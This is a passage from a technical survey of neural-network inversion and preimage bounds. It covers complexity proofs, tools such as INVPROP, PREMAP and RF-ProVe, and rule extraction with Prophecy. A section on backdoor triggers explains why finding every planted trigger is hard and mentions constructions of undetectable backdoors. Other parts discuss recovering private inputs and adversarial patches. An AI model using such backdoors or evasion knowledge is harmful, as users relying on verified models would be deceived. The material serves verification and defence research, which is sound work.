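However, the theorem only covers extremely accurate approximations. It rules out a typical error of 1/(60B) per output, where B is the largest number of clauses that any variable appears in. The published proof takes B to be at least 10 million, which makes the error less than two billionths. The corresponding limit on errors in the recovered input is even smaller. An attacker would be satisfied with pixels that are off by a thousandth, and the theorem does not show that recovering them this accurately is hard. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that recovering the real input in polynomial time is impossible.

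They also tested a defence that trains a network to keep its internal representations of different inputs close together. On synthetic data, it raised the mean squared error of the recovered inputs only from 1.92 to 2.08, while the network's test accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0%.

### Is a layer injective?

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* gave a test for whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never loses information. The layer passes if, for every activation pattern that occurs, the active neurons give enough independent equations to determine the input. A single failing pattern proves that the layer is not injective, so deciding injectivity is in co-NP. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete.

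The construction starts from a set of points joined by arrows. Each point i has a number xᵢ, except for one point whose number is fixed at 0. An arrow from i to j becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ). When this neuron is on, its output is the difference between the two numbers. If the arrows whose neurons are on connect all the points, an observer can start at the fixed point and work out every other number. If they leave a group of points cut off from the fixed point, all the numbers in that group can shift slightly together without changing the output. The layer is therefore injective unless some input cuts off a group in this way, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard.

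The injective pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) corresponds to two points with an arrow in each direction. Whenever x is not 0, one of the arrows is on. Without the second arrow, the points would be disconnected for every negative x.

For layers with few inputs, the same paper gives a much faster algorithm. It searches for an input at which the neurons that are on do not determine all d input numbers, and it keeps a list of neurons that it assumes to be on. At each step it considers the neurons that would add a new independent equation. If some input turns all of them off, the search succeeds. Otherwise, every input left to search turns on at least one of them. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that some d + 1 of these neurons are enough to cover all those inputs, so the algorithm only has to try d + 1 options. Each option adds an independent equation, so after d steps the equations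 determine the input and that line of search ends.

The search has at most about (d + 1)ᵈ branches, however many neurons the layer has. With d = 5 inputs, that is 7,776. Checking every activation pattern of a 1,000-neuron layer with the same 5 inputs could take around 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, steps. But for a 784-pixel image, (d + 1)ᵈ has 2,270 digits.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on a chosen quantity, such as the number of inputs. Deciding whether a network can reach an output is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows this by translating a well-known hard problem, finding a group of mutually connected points in a graph, into a two-layer ReLU network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to the size of the group. Exact methods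 in general therefore probably can't avoid the growth that Vincent and Schwager reported, where the number of regions is roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs.

Less is known about the injectivity of deeper networks. If every layer is injective, so is the whole network, but the converse is false, because a later layer only needs to be injective on the values that earlier layers can produce. Froese and colleagues leave open whether deciding injectivity is still in co-NP when there are several layers.

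### How many inputs?

An engineer who learns that a dangerous output is reachable may want to know whether half of all inputs lead to it or only one in a trillion. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks and preserves the number of solutions.

A network can do this with Sälzer and Lange's filter. If we attach one filter to each of the example network's three inputs and require every filter to output 0 while the network outputs 2, the preimage consists of exactly six points, one for each solution of the puzzle. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. If every clause has only two literals, a computer can find a solution in polynomial time, but counting the solutions is still #P-complete.

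Because exact preimages are this hard to compute, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) settle for statistical guarantees in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. To test whether a box of inputs lies almost entirely inside the preimage, they run the network on random points from the box and accept the box only if every point produces the desired output. If less than a fraction R of the box is in the preimage, the probability that n points all pass is less than Rⁿ. For R = 99%, this probability is below 0.1% with 688 points, however many inputs or neurons the network has.

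Random sampling will almost never find a very small preimage. If a puzzle has 100 variables and a single solution, then by the rounding argument, the inputs with the target output fill at most 1 part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the cube of inputs between 0 and 1.

### Does the output pin down the input?

Wurm's question about privacy is whether all admissible inputs that produce a given output lie within a distance δ of each other. A "no" answer has a short proof: the activation patterns of two inputs that are too far apart. Given these patterns, linear programming can find such a pair. Tools that verify ReLU networks can therefore answer the question by analysing two copies of the network together.

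To prove that the question is co-NP-complete, Wurm takes any network and adds an input t, between 0 and 1, that is not connected to anything. If some input produces the target output, it does so with both t = 0 and t = 1, so the preimage contains two points at a distance of 1. If no input produces it, the preimage is empty and has no two points to compare. Deciding whether all points in the preimage are within ½ of each other is therefore the same as deciding whether the preimage is empty.

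Wurm acknowledges that the proof depends on empty preimages. Someone who has observed an output already knows that at least one input produces it, and Wurm leaves open whether the question is still hard in that case.

A small change to the 3-SAT network suggests that it is hard to tell whether all the inputs behind a given output are close together, at least when distance means the largest difference in any single input number. In the modified network, the 3-SAT inputs run from 0 to ¼ instead of from 0 to 1. An added neuron computes g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)), where M is the 3-SAT network's output and m is the number of clauses. This neuron outputs 1 at every solution, and it outputs 0 everywhere if the puzzle has no solution. The modified network also has an extra input t between 0 and 1, and its final output is ReLU(t − g). Setting t = 0 always gives 0, so the preimage of 0 is never empty. If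 the puzzle has no solution, an output of 0 forces t to be 0, and the other inputs can differ by at most ¼. If the puzzle has a solution, the output at that solution is 0 for every t from 0 to 1, so inputs that give 0 can differ by 1. Deciding whether the inputs behind an output of 0 are all within ½ of each other therefore means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

Wurm also classifies a stricter privacy question, whether a secret part of the input has no effect at all on the output. This question is also co-NP-complete, but it has little practical use. Almost any trained network would fail the test if the secret was correlated with anything in its training data, though the effect on the output would usually be too small to matter.

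### Is there a trigger?

A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose. Wurm asks whether a given patch can be filled with values from a finite list so that the network assigns every input containing the patch to the attacker's chosen class.

In the example network, let the patch cover a and b, and let the attacker's class win whenever the output is below 1.5. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 makes both A and not B false. The two clauses then reduce to C and not C, which cannot both be true, so the output is at most 1 whatever c is, and this setting is a trigger. In general, a trigger exists if some setting of the patch leaves a puzzle with no solution. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete because finding a trigger involves searching over patch settings and, for each one, proving that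 no completion works.

A verifier can supply the proof for a single candidate. But Wurm shows that, in the worst case, no method is guaranteed to find every trigger with only polynomially many calls to a verifier, unless several complexity classes that computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same. Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptographic assumptions to construct backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

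Wurm's proof requires the patch values to come from a finite list. If they can be any real numbers, an attacker can set an input to ½, which makes a variable and its negation both false. The one-clause puzzle (A or not A or A) is true for either value of A, yet a = ½ gives an output of 0, so it looks like a trigger. Wurm suggests this may explain why detection methods that search over continuous pixel values often report triggers that nobody planted. The idea is plausible, but Wurm offers no experiment to support it.

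### Trained networks and the worst case

All of these results concern the worst case. The proofs use networks constructed to encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to recognize digits may be much easier to analyse.

Several restrictions make the problems easier. Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Generators with random weights are easy to invert, with high probability, if each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. Practical tools also often do far better than the worst case. Vincent and Schwager, for example, got quick answers about collision-avoidance networks. Verification tools compete every year on standard benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organizers ran all the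 tools on the same type of hardware to compare their speed and the size of network they could handle.

This gap may exist because hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights. In Wurm's network, for example, the value of A must start rising exactly where the value of not A reaches 0. Trained weights are messier, and a little random noise might destroy whatever makes a network hard. A similar effect is known to occur with the simplex method for linear programming, which can be extremely slow on specially constructed problems but becomes fast on average after slight random changes to the numbers. The study of such effects is called smoothed analysis.

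Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that the precedent does not extend to exact verification of ReLU networks. Even with independent random noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

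The proof must ensure that the noise does not change the answer. In Wurm's network, the highest possible output is m for a puzzle with a solution and at most m − 1 for one without. This difference of 1 stays the same as the puzzle grows, while the combined effect of the noise increases. Soltanalian therefore uses puzzles that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. In a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU neurons per clause, the highest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30. Both this difference and the noise's effect grow in proportion to m, but at this noise level the difference is large enough that the probability of the noise changing the answer is at most e^(−m/8). For the smallest puzzles in the proof, which have 64 clauses, that is less than 0.04%.

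In a numerical check, Soltanalian measured how much noise the networks could take before the proof's guarantee failed half the time. When the gap between the two cases grew with the network, this noise level stayed at about 0.0011 from 32 neurons to 4,096. When the gap was only a single clause, the noise level fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

The theorem still concerns networks that someone has chosen to be hard before adding the noise. Soltanalian notes that it does not predict how long a verifier will take on a typical trained network. It also does not rule out fast algorithms when a network has few inputs, when few neurons can switch on or off within the allowed range, or when training has created wide margins between outputs. If trained networks are easier to invert than logic puzzles, structure of this kind is probably the reason, since noisy weights alone do not make inversion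 easy.

Worst-case hardness does little to protect privacy. Inversion can be NP-hard because of a few contrived outputs and still be easy for the outputs that real users' data produce. A company that relies on inversion being hard needs it to be hard for nearly every input, as cryptographers require of a hash function.

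## Bounding the inputs that lead to an unsafe or chosen output

Computing an exact preimage is impractical for most networks, but a bound is often enough. For example, an engineer can show that a drone will not hit a wall by finding a simpler set that is certain to contain every state leading to a collision, and checking that it does not overlap the drone's starting states. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes such over-approximations. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2024) computes under-approximations, which lie inside the true preimage. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) extends that method to both kinds of bound. All these tools rely on linear relaxation, which bounds each ReLU with straight lines.

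### One neuron between two lines

For a single ReLU neuron whose input x lies between −1 and 2, the exact preimage of outputs of at least 1 is [1, 2]. Linear relaxation bounds the graph of ReLU on this input range with one line from above and one from below.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph and has the formula (2/3)(x + 1). Wherever ReLU is at least 1, this line is too, so the inputs where the line is at least 1 include the whole preimage. These inputs form the interval [0.5, 2], which over-approximates the preimage.

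The lower line can be ax for any slope a between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay on or below ReLU. Wherever the line is at least 1, ReLU is too, so the inputs where this holds form an under-approximation of the preimage. With a = 0.5, the under-approximation is the single point x = 2, while a = 1 gives [1, 2], the entire preimage. PREMAP therefore adjusts the slopes to make the under-approximation as large as possible.

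A neuron needs relaxing only if its input can be either positive or negative. Otherwise it is always on or always off, and a single line describes it exactly.

### From one neuron to a network

The function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x)

shows how the lines combine. Let x again lie between −1 and 2, and ask when f(x) is at least 1. The exact answer is again [1, 2]. Both ReLUs receive numbers between −1 and 2, so the same lines apply to each. An upper line for f uses the upper line for ReLU(x) but the lower line for ReLU(1 − x), because subtracting a smaller number leaves a larger result:

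f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − (1 − x) = (5/3)x − 1/3

The right-hand side is at least 1 when x ≥ 0.8, so the over-approximation is [0.8, 2]. Exchanging upper and lower lines gives

f(x) ≥ x − (2/3)(2 − x) = (5/3)x − 4/3

and the under-approximation [1.4, 2].

In a deeper network, the algorithm works backward from the output one layer at a time, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the neuron's weight. This produces an affine upper bound and an affine lower bound on the output, both in terms of the input. Each linear condition on the output then becomes a linear inequality on the input, and these inequalities together define a polyhedron.

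This avoids the exact algorithm's exponential number of pieces, but the bounds can be very loose. The lines depend on the range of numbers that each neuron can receive, and the algorithm has to estimate those ranges by the same method. A wide range in an early layer makes the lines fit poorly, which widens the estimated ranges in later layers.

### How INVPROP uses the output condition

Ordinary verification usually starts from a small set of inputs, such as slightly altered copies of one photograph, so the ranges are narrow from the start. In the inverse problem, the input can be anything the network accepts, so ranges computed from the input alone are so wide that they are almost useless. INVPROP narrows them by also using the condition on the output.

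In the example, every input with f(x) ≥ 1 lies in [0.8, 2]. For these inputs, ReLU(x) equals x, and 1 − x lies between −1 and 0.2. The upper line for f then becomes x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, which is at least 1 exactly when x ≥ 1, so the second round finds the exact preimage. The new line is not an upper bound at x = −1, where it gives −3 and f is −2, but INVPROP only needs the bound to hold for inputs that satisfy the condition.

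INVPROP finds limits such as 0.8 with a standard technique from optimization, the Lagrange multiplier. If f(x) ≥ 1 and γ is zero or positive, then

x ≥ x + γ(1 − f(x))

because the added term cannot be positive. Replacing f(x) with its upper line gives x ≥ x + γ(4/3 − (5/3)x). With γ = 0, this adds nothing to the original limit of −1. With γ = 0.6, the terms in x cancel and the right-hand side is 0.8. Every γ of zero or more gives a valid limit, so the algorithm can search for a good one by small adjustments on a graphics card, without the slow linear programs that earlier methods needed.

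INVPROP passes limits both forwards and backwards, as Thrun's interval method does, so it has to tighten the limits on all the layers repeatedly. In one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated tightening narrowed the ranges in a hidden layer about a hundredfold and shrank the final over-approximation about ten-thousandfold. The computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

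### Splitting inputs or neurons

A single polyhedron poorly fits a preimage that is bent or has separate parts, so both tools can divide the problem and bound each part separately.

Input splitting cuts the range of one input in half. Cutting the single neuron's range at 0.5 makes its over-approximation exact. On [0.5, 2] the neuron is always on, and on [−1, 0.5] the new upper line is at most 0.5, so no input there can give an output of 1. Splitting works well with a few inputs, but cutting every pixel of a 784-pixel image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts.

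For images, PREMAP instead splits on neurons. It picks a neuron that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. In each case, a single exact line replaces the two loose ones. Splitting every such neuron would recover the exact preimage, but in exponentially many pieces, so the method depends on choosing a few splits well. PREMAP runs the network on random points to estimate where the bound and the true preimage differ most, and splits there next. It can stop at any time and still return a valid bound.

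### What each bound can prove

An over-approximation of the inputs that produce a given output contains every such input in the region under study, so if it is empty, no input in that region produces the output. It may also contain inputs that do not produce that output. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) states that when such a bound fails to prove a property, "no conclusions can be drawn".

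Every input in an under-approximation of an output's preimage produces that output, so a non-empty under-approximation proves that the output can occur, while an empty one proves nothing. An engineer needs an under-approximation to guarantee a correct output and an over-approximation to avoid an unsafe one.

The bounds also limit the proportion of inputs that give the chosen output. If an under-approximation fills 90% of a region, at least 90% of the inputs there give that output, while an over-approximation gives an upper limit. The tools prove that each polyhedron is a valid bound, but they usually estimate its volume from random points, so the percentages are less certain than the bounds.

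### Control systems

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on an object that moves along a line while a small network controls its acceleration. They asked which states lead to an obstacle up to ten time steps later. A single step, including the equations of motion, fits into a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, and chaining ten copies gives a network of 21 layers. INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute an over-approximation with 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. The best available earlier tool took 43 seconds, and its over-approximation was 4,021 times too large because its errors grew with every step. For a drone with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds instead of 662, and its bound was 257 times smaller than the earlier tool's best.

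Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with Matoba and Fleuret's exact method on two small tasks, choosing a parking space and avoiding aircraft collisions. They then ran PREMAP on networks too large for the exact method, including a controller for Dubinsrejoin, a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation. Coverage in the table is the volume of the bound divided by the volume of the true preimage, so it is below 100% for an under-approximation and above 100% for an over-approximation. PREMAP stopped when it reached a target, and the target was less strict for Dubinsrejoin.

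| Task | Exact method | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (2 layers of 10 neurons) | 13 polyhedra, 3,175 s | 4 polyhedra, 94.5%, 1.1 s | 4 polyhedra, 108.1%, 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collisions (average of 9 networks) | 131 polyhedra, 6,363 s | 15 polyhedra, 90.8%, 10.8 s | 1 polyhedron, 104.1%, 1.0 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (2 layers of 256 neurons) | Too large | 677 polyhedra, 75.0%, 590 s | 43 polyhedra, 124.4%, 42 s |

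On the parking task, INVPROP's over-approximation was slightly tighter than PREMAP's and took less time. PREMAP did much better on the larger controllers. On an easier version of Dubinsrejoin, its over-approximation reached 123% in 9 seconds, while INVPROP's was still at 188% after 6 minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how PREMAP chooses where to split, and suggest combining that method with INVPROP's tighter ranges.

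### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier may assign high confidence to an input unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is to add an output for unfamiliar inputs and train it on artificial outliers. Kotha and colleagues examined such a network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and bounded the set of inputs that it classifies as familiar. This set has two separate parts, so a single convex shape fits it badly. INVPROP's first bound had 4.39 times the true volume. Solving exactly for the positions of the same 40 cutting lines took 26 minutes and gave 1.47 times the true volume, which is about the tightest bound possible with these lines without splitting the input square. When INVPROP split the square into four, it reached 1.14 times the true volume in 12 seconds.

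Every input outside this bound is certain to count as unfamiliar, but inputs inside it are not certain to count as familiar. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) added an under-approximation, which contains only inputs certain to count as familiar, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. With PREMAP2, their faster successor to PREMAP, they computed both bounds in about ten seconds without a graphics card, leaving only the thin strip between the bounds undecided.

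They also used the two bounds to compare how often a small network predicted a high income for women and for men. The person's sex was not an input. By their estimates, the rate was between 51.1% and 53.2% for women and between 66.9% and 68.5% for men, so the gap is between 13.7 and 17.4 percentage points. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network breaks their fairness limit of 15 points, but the bounds also allow a gap of 14 points, which is within the limit.

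### Noise and patches on images

For image classifiers, the usual question is which altered versions of an image still receive the correct label. Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on an MNIST digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.06, PREMAP covered the whole preimage with two polyhedra in three seconds. At 0.09, it took 563 polyhedra and six minutes to cover 75%. Reaching 75% required a multiplier like INVPROP's γ, which makes each split on a neuron tighten the bounds throughout the network, and coverage stopped at 16.5% without it.

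PREMAP can also approximate the preimage when a small patch of pixels may take any values. For a 7 × 7 patch in the corner, it covered 86% of the preimage in 6 seconds. For a 4 × 4 patch in the centre, it covered only 43% after more than eight minutes, probably because central pixels affect many more neurons.

In another test, with noise of up to 0.04, a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN ran out of time before deciding whether any altered image would fool the network. PREMAP took three seconds to find polyhedra that appeared to fill the entire region. Some altered images might still fool the network, because Zhang and colleagues measured the coverage by sampling, and random samples could easily miss a tiny set of failures that an attacker could find by searching.

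The original PREMAP works poorly on convolutional networks, which have many neurons because they apply the same small filters all over an image. PREMAP2 chooses its splits mainly by how loosely the lines fit each neuron. It also discards some cases early and passes the consequences of each split back to earlier layers. Björklund and colleagues tested it on 32 × 32 pixel photographs of traffic signs, with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. The goal was to cover 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. When cases that were easy for every method were excluded, PREMAP2 succeeded in 68% of cases on a convolutional network and the original PREMAP in 30%. On an ordinary network with three layers of 300 neurons, the figures were 79% and 32%.

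PREMAP2 did worse than the original PREMAP on at least one task, Dubinsrejoin. Björklund and colleagues ran PREMAP2 only with splits on neurons, and it covered 47% of the preimage in ten minutes. The original PREMAP, which split on the inputs, had reached 75% in about three minutes.

High coverage is also less reassuring about deliberate attacks than about accidents. Suppose a network labels a stop sign correctly for 95% of all possible colourings of a patch on the sign. That is reassuring if the patch is caused by dirt or glare, although the colours of real dirt are not uniformly random. But an attacker designing a sticker needs only one colouring from the other 5%.

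Ruling out every attack requires proving that the preimage of the wrong labels is empty. INVPROP can help with this too, because assuming that the label is wrong places a condition on the output. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to the verifier α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. To save time, they tightened bounds only in the last two intermediate layers. Of the 116 cases that the verifier could not settle immediately, it proved 48 without INVPROP and 54 with it, given five minutes per case.

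### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

Marzari and colleagues gave up certainty for speed. Their rule accepts a box of inputs after enough successful random tests. Their tool, RF-ProVe, finds candidate boxes with a machine-learning method called a random forest. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict which of them produce the chosen output. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and a box becomes a candidate if all the sampled inputs in it produce that output. RF-ProVe then tests each candidate on about 1,380 fresh points, enough for 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of an accepted box produces the chosen output.

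On the aircraft-collision networks, Marzari and colleagues' RF-ProVe matched PREMAP's coverage with the same number of pieces in 0.3 seconds instead of 12.8. On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, but about 0.3% of the boxes' volume lay outside the preimage. PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 polyhedra in 11 minutes, with no errors. Without the fresh tests, RF-ProVe's error on Dubinsrejoin rose to 3.4%.

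RF-ProVe only runs the network forwards, so it does not need the weights. But it needs random points to land in the preimage, which becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows. Marzari and colleagues also proved a theorem that guarantees coverage, but their experiments fall far short of meeting its conditions. With their settings and four inputs, the theorem would require more than a billion training points. It therefore does not guarantee the coverage they report, which they measured. An error of 0.3% may be unacceptable if the inputs RF-ProVe gets wrong are the ones that cause a crash.

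### Networks designed to have simple preimages

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, avoided the difficulty by training a different kind of model. Their system, TRIO, predicts a single number from the formula

F(x) = min over r of [βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x))]

Each component r has a centre, and dᵣ(x) is the distance from x to that centre, with some directions stretched more than others. The function φᵣ starts at 0 and always increases, and can be a neural network. The constant βᵣ is the component's lowest possible value.

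With one input and two components, F might be the smaller of x² and 1 + 2|x − 5|. Then F(x) ≤ 4 whenever x² ≤ 4, which gives [−2, 2], or 1 + 2|x − 5| ≤ 4, which gives [3.5, 6.5], so the preimage is the union of these intervals. With more inputs, the intervals become ellipsoids, at most one per component. The function φᵣ, however complicated, affects only the ellipsoid's size. An engineer looking for the cheapest design that meets a target can search each ellipsoid separately, and if the cost is linear, a formula gives the answer.

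Hess and Feuerriegel proved that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough components. But the preimage is exact only for the trained model. If the model mispredicts how a real design performs, its preimage will include bad designs or leave out good ones. TRIO can invert an existing network only by training a new model to imitate it.

### Finding violations while training a safety certificate

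A preimage can also be useful during training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* concerns networks that define a set of safe states for a machine. The network V gives each state a number, and states with V ≤ 0 count as safe. For this set to be trustworthy, every state in it must satisfy the safety rules, and the machine's next state must also be in the set. Once in the set, the machine can then never leave it.

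Earlier training methods searched for individual states that break these conditions and corrected the network on them. They can miss whole regions of violations, which a slow exact verifier then has to find. The new method uses a random forest, as RF-ProVe does, to map the preimage of the violations. It draws states from the mapped regions, checks each one exactly and trains the network on the real violations. The exact verifier still makes the final check, so mistakes in the map can slow training but cannot produce a false certificate.

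On four standard control problems and a small racing car, this shortened the time to certification and generally gave larger safe sets. The researchers then used the certificate to override the car's normal controller whenever its next action would take the car out of the safe set, and recorded no safety violations on a real track. However, the verifier checks a network trained to imitate the car's motion, and the formal guarantee assumes that this network matches the real car throughout the safe set.

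### How large a network can these tools handle?

The largest network in these experiments is the object detector, with 167,000 neurons, but INVPROP only helped to show that certain preimages of it were empty. The largest network whose preimages PREMAP2 described is the convolutional traffic-sign classifier, with about 33,700 ReLU neurons. Even there, at most 108 input values could vary, three colour values for each pixel in a 6 × 6 patch.

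Language models are far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons in the parts of its layers that most resemble the networks above. It computes a value for each of these neurons at every token, so a 1,000-token prompt involves about 4.7 billion values, about 28,000 times as many as in the object detector. Developers rarely publish the sizes of today's leading models.

Language models are hard to bound for a reason besides their size. They are transformers, whose attention operation multiplies together numbers that both depend on the input. Fixing which neurons are on therefore no longer makes the network affine, so splitting on neurons does not remove all the error. Björklund and colleagues list transformers among the architectures they hope to handle in future.

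## Extracting rules that say when a network gives an answer

A polyhedron in the input space of an image classifier is a list of inequalities about hundreds of pixels, which tells a reader little. Rules about a network's inner neurons can be shorter and cover more inputs. For example, one rule might be that the network answers "5" whenever neurons 3 and 17 are on and neuron 8 is off. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds such rules and tries to prove them. The method first appeared in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019). The "if" part of each rule is a precondition that guarantees a stated property of the output. Thrun and Maire also extracted if-then rules, but theirs were about the inputs.

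### Finding a candidate rule

Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records which neurons in a chosen layer are on and whether the output has the property of interest. It then trains a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict the property from which neurons are on. Each path through the tree ends in a group of inputs. If the output has the property for every input in the group, the answers along the path become a candidate rule. The number of inputs in the group is the rule's support.

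The 2019 paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and four hidden neurons, here called p, q, r and s:

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

r = ReLU(0.5p − 0.2q), s = ReLU(−0.5p + 0.1q)

The score for class 1 is r − s and the score for class 2 is s − r, so the network chooses class 1 when r is greater than s. The data consist of five inputs:

| Input | p | q | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
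| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

Both inputs with p on and q off belong to class 1, so the tree produces the rule "if p is on and q is off, the network outputs class 1". The inputs with both neurons on belong to different classes, so they produce no rule.

This rule is true because when q is 0 and p is positive, r equals 0.5p and s equals 0, so r is greater than s. But a rule can fit the data and still be false. The shorter rule "if q is off, the network chooses class 1" also fits all five inputs, yet the input (−1, 0) turns every neuron off and gives both classes a score of 0.

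### Proving the rule

For a larger network, Prophecy uses a solver named Marabou. Prophecy first collects the training inputs that satisfy the rule and records the smallest and largest values of each input number and of each neuron in the chosen layer. These ranges form a box around the data. For every other class, Prophecy then uses Marabou to check whether any input in the box gives that class a higher score. If no input does, Marabou has proved the rule inside the box.

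If Marabou finds a counterexample or times out, Prophecy narrows the layer's values to those of a single training input and, if necessary, the input to that one example too. The last check always succeeds, but it only confirms the answer the network already gave for that one input. Even a proof on the first attempt does not cover the whole rule, because inputs outside the box can also satisfy it.

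When a proof failed, the 2019 version added conditions on more neurons in the same layer instead of using boxes around the data. It chose neurons that were on for all the supporting inputs or off for all of them. The added conditions make the rule narrower, but a successful proof then covers every input that satisfies the rule.

### One rule, several regions

In the toy network, the rule "if r is on and s is off, the network chooses class 1" is true because r is then positive and s is 0. Checking each activation pattern of the earlier neurons shows which inputs the rule covers. The neuron r is on only if p is greater than 0.4q, and whenever r is on, s is off.

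| p | q | Inputs that turn r on and s off |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ < 3x₁/7 |
| off | on | None |
| off | off | None |

Each of the first two rows describes one polyhedron. A rule about an inner layer does not fix the neurons in earlier layers, so it covers one polyhedron for every activation pattern of those neurons that is compatible with the rule. A rule that fixes all the neurons up to some layer covers only one polyhedron.

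The rule about r and s covers the entire preimage of class 1, because r can exceed s only when r is on. The rule about p and q covers only the first row of the table, so it misses other inputs in class 1, such as (1, 0). Every proved rule under-approximates the preimage, like the polyhedra that PREMAP finds.

Together, all such pieces make up the whole preimage, as long as the output condition splits any activation pattern whose inputs belong to different classes. Computing every piece is as impractical as Forets and Schilling's backward method, so Gopinath and colleagues look for a few pieces that cover many inputs.

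A rule extracted from a layer close to the output can cover the whole preimage, but it may only restate that the winning class has the highest score.

### Results on trained networks

The 2025 version of Prophecy also allows conditions on neurons' values, such as "neuron 2 outputs at most 5.02". In the table, precision is how often new inputs that satisfy the rule also have the output property.

| Network | Output property | Neurons in the rule | Precision | Proof |
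|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Correctly labelled 2 | On/off status in a 32-neuron layer | 94.7% | Against six of the nine other digits |
| MNIST digits | Correctly labelled 5 | Values in a 10-neuron layer | 100% | Complete inside the box, in 15 seconds |
| MNIST digits | Wrong label | Values in a 32-neuron layer | 80% | None reported |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | Each of the five advisories | Values in an inner layer | Not reported | None reported |
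| Noise from an aircraft wing | Prediction error below 0.192 | Values in an inner layer | Not reported | None reported |
| CLIP (images and captions) | Correct label | 6 of 263,168 values | 67.0% | None |
| CLIP (images and captions) | Wrong label | 3 of 263,168 values | 36.4% | None |

The proof for the digit 5 is complete but mostly trivial. The layer has ten neurons, one per digit, so it appears to hold the class scores. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score except that of 9 to be at most 1,778.3. These bounds already imply that 5 beats eight of the nine other digits, so the solver was needed only for the 9. The rule for the digit 2 uses an earlier layer and is more informative, but Marabou ran out of time on three of the other digits.

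CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. It can classify a picture by choosing between captions such as "car" and "truck". Gopinath and colleagues took 81 seconds to extract rules for when its labels are correct or incorrect. They write that these rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour, but the test results do not support this. The rule for correct labels had a precision of 67.0%, which is no better than chance because CLIP had labelled 100 of the 149 test images (67.1%) correctly. The rule for wrong labels applied to only 11 test images, and CLIP had mislabelled 4 of those. With 348 training images and 263,168 values to choose from, a decision tree can easily find conditions that separate the images by coincidence.

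A second attempt used separate labels for cars and trucks. The rule for correctly labelled cars had a precision of 59%, but a rule that simply recognized cars would have reached 70%.

The most substantial proofs are in the 2019 paper and concern one of the ACAS Xu networks. Decision trees produced 25 rules from 384,221 inputs. One rule for "clear of conflict" was supported by 109,417 of those inputs, and the solver proved a narrower version of it within five minutes. Gopinath and colleagues also took complete activation patterns from the supporting inputs and proved that the network gives the same answer throughout 3,600 of the resulting polyhedra, at about a minute each.

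Such a rule can help prove a safety property. One property required the network to advise "clear of conflict" for a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. The researchers first proved that a narrower version of the inner rule guarantees this advice, and then that all inputs in the range satisfy the narrower rule. The two proofs took 7 minutes in total, while a direct proof took 31 minutes. For two other properties, no single rule covered all the relevant training inputs.

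### Are the rules true, consistent and complete?

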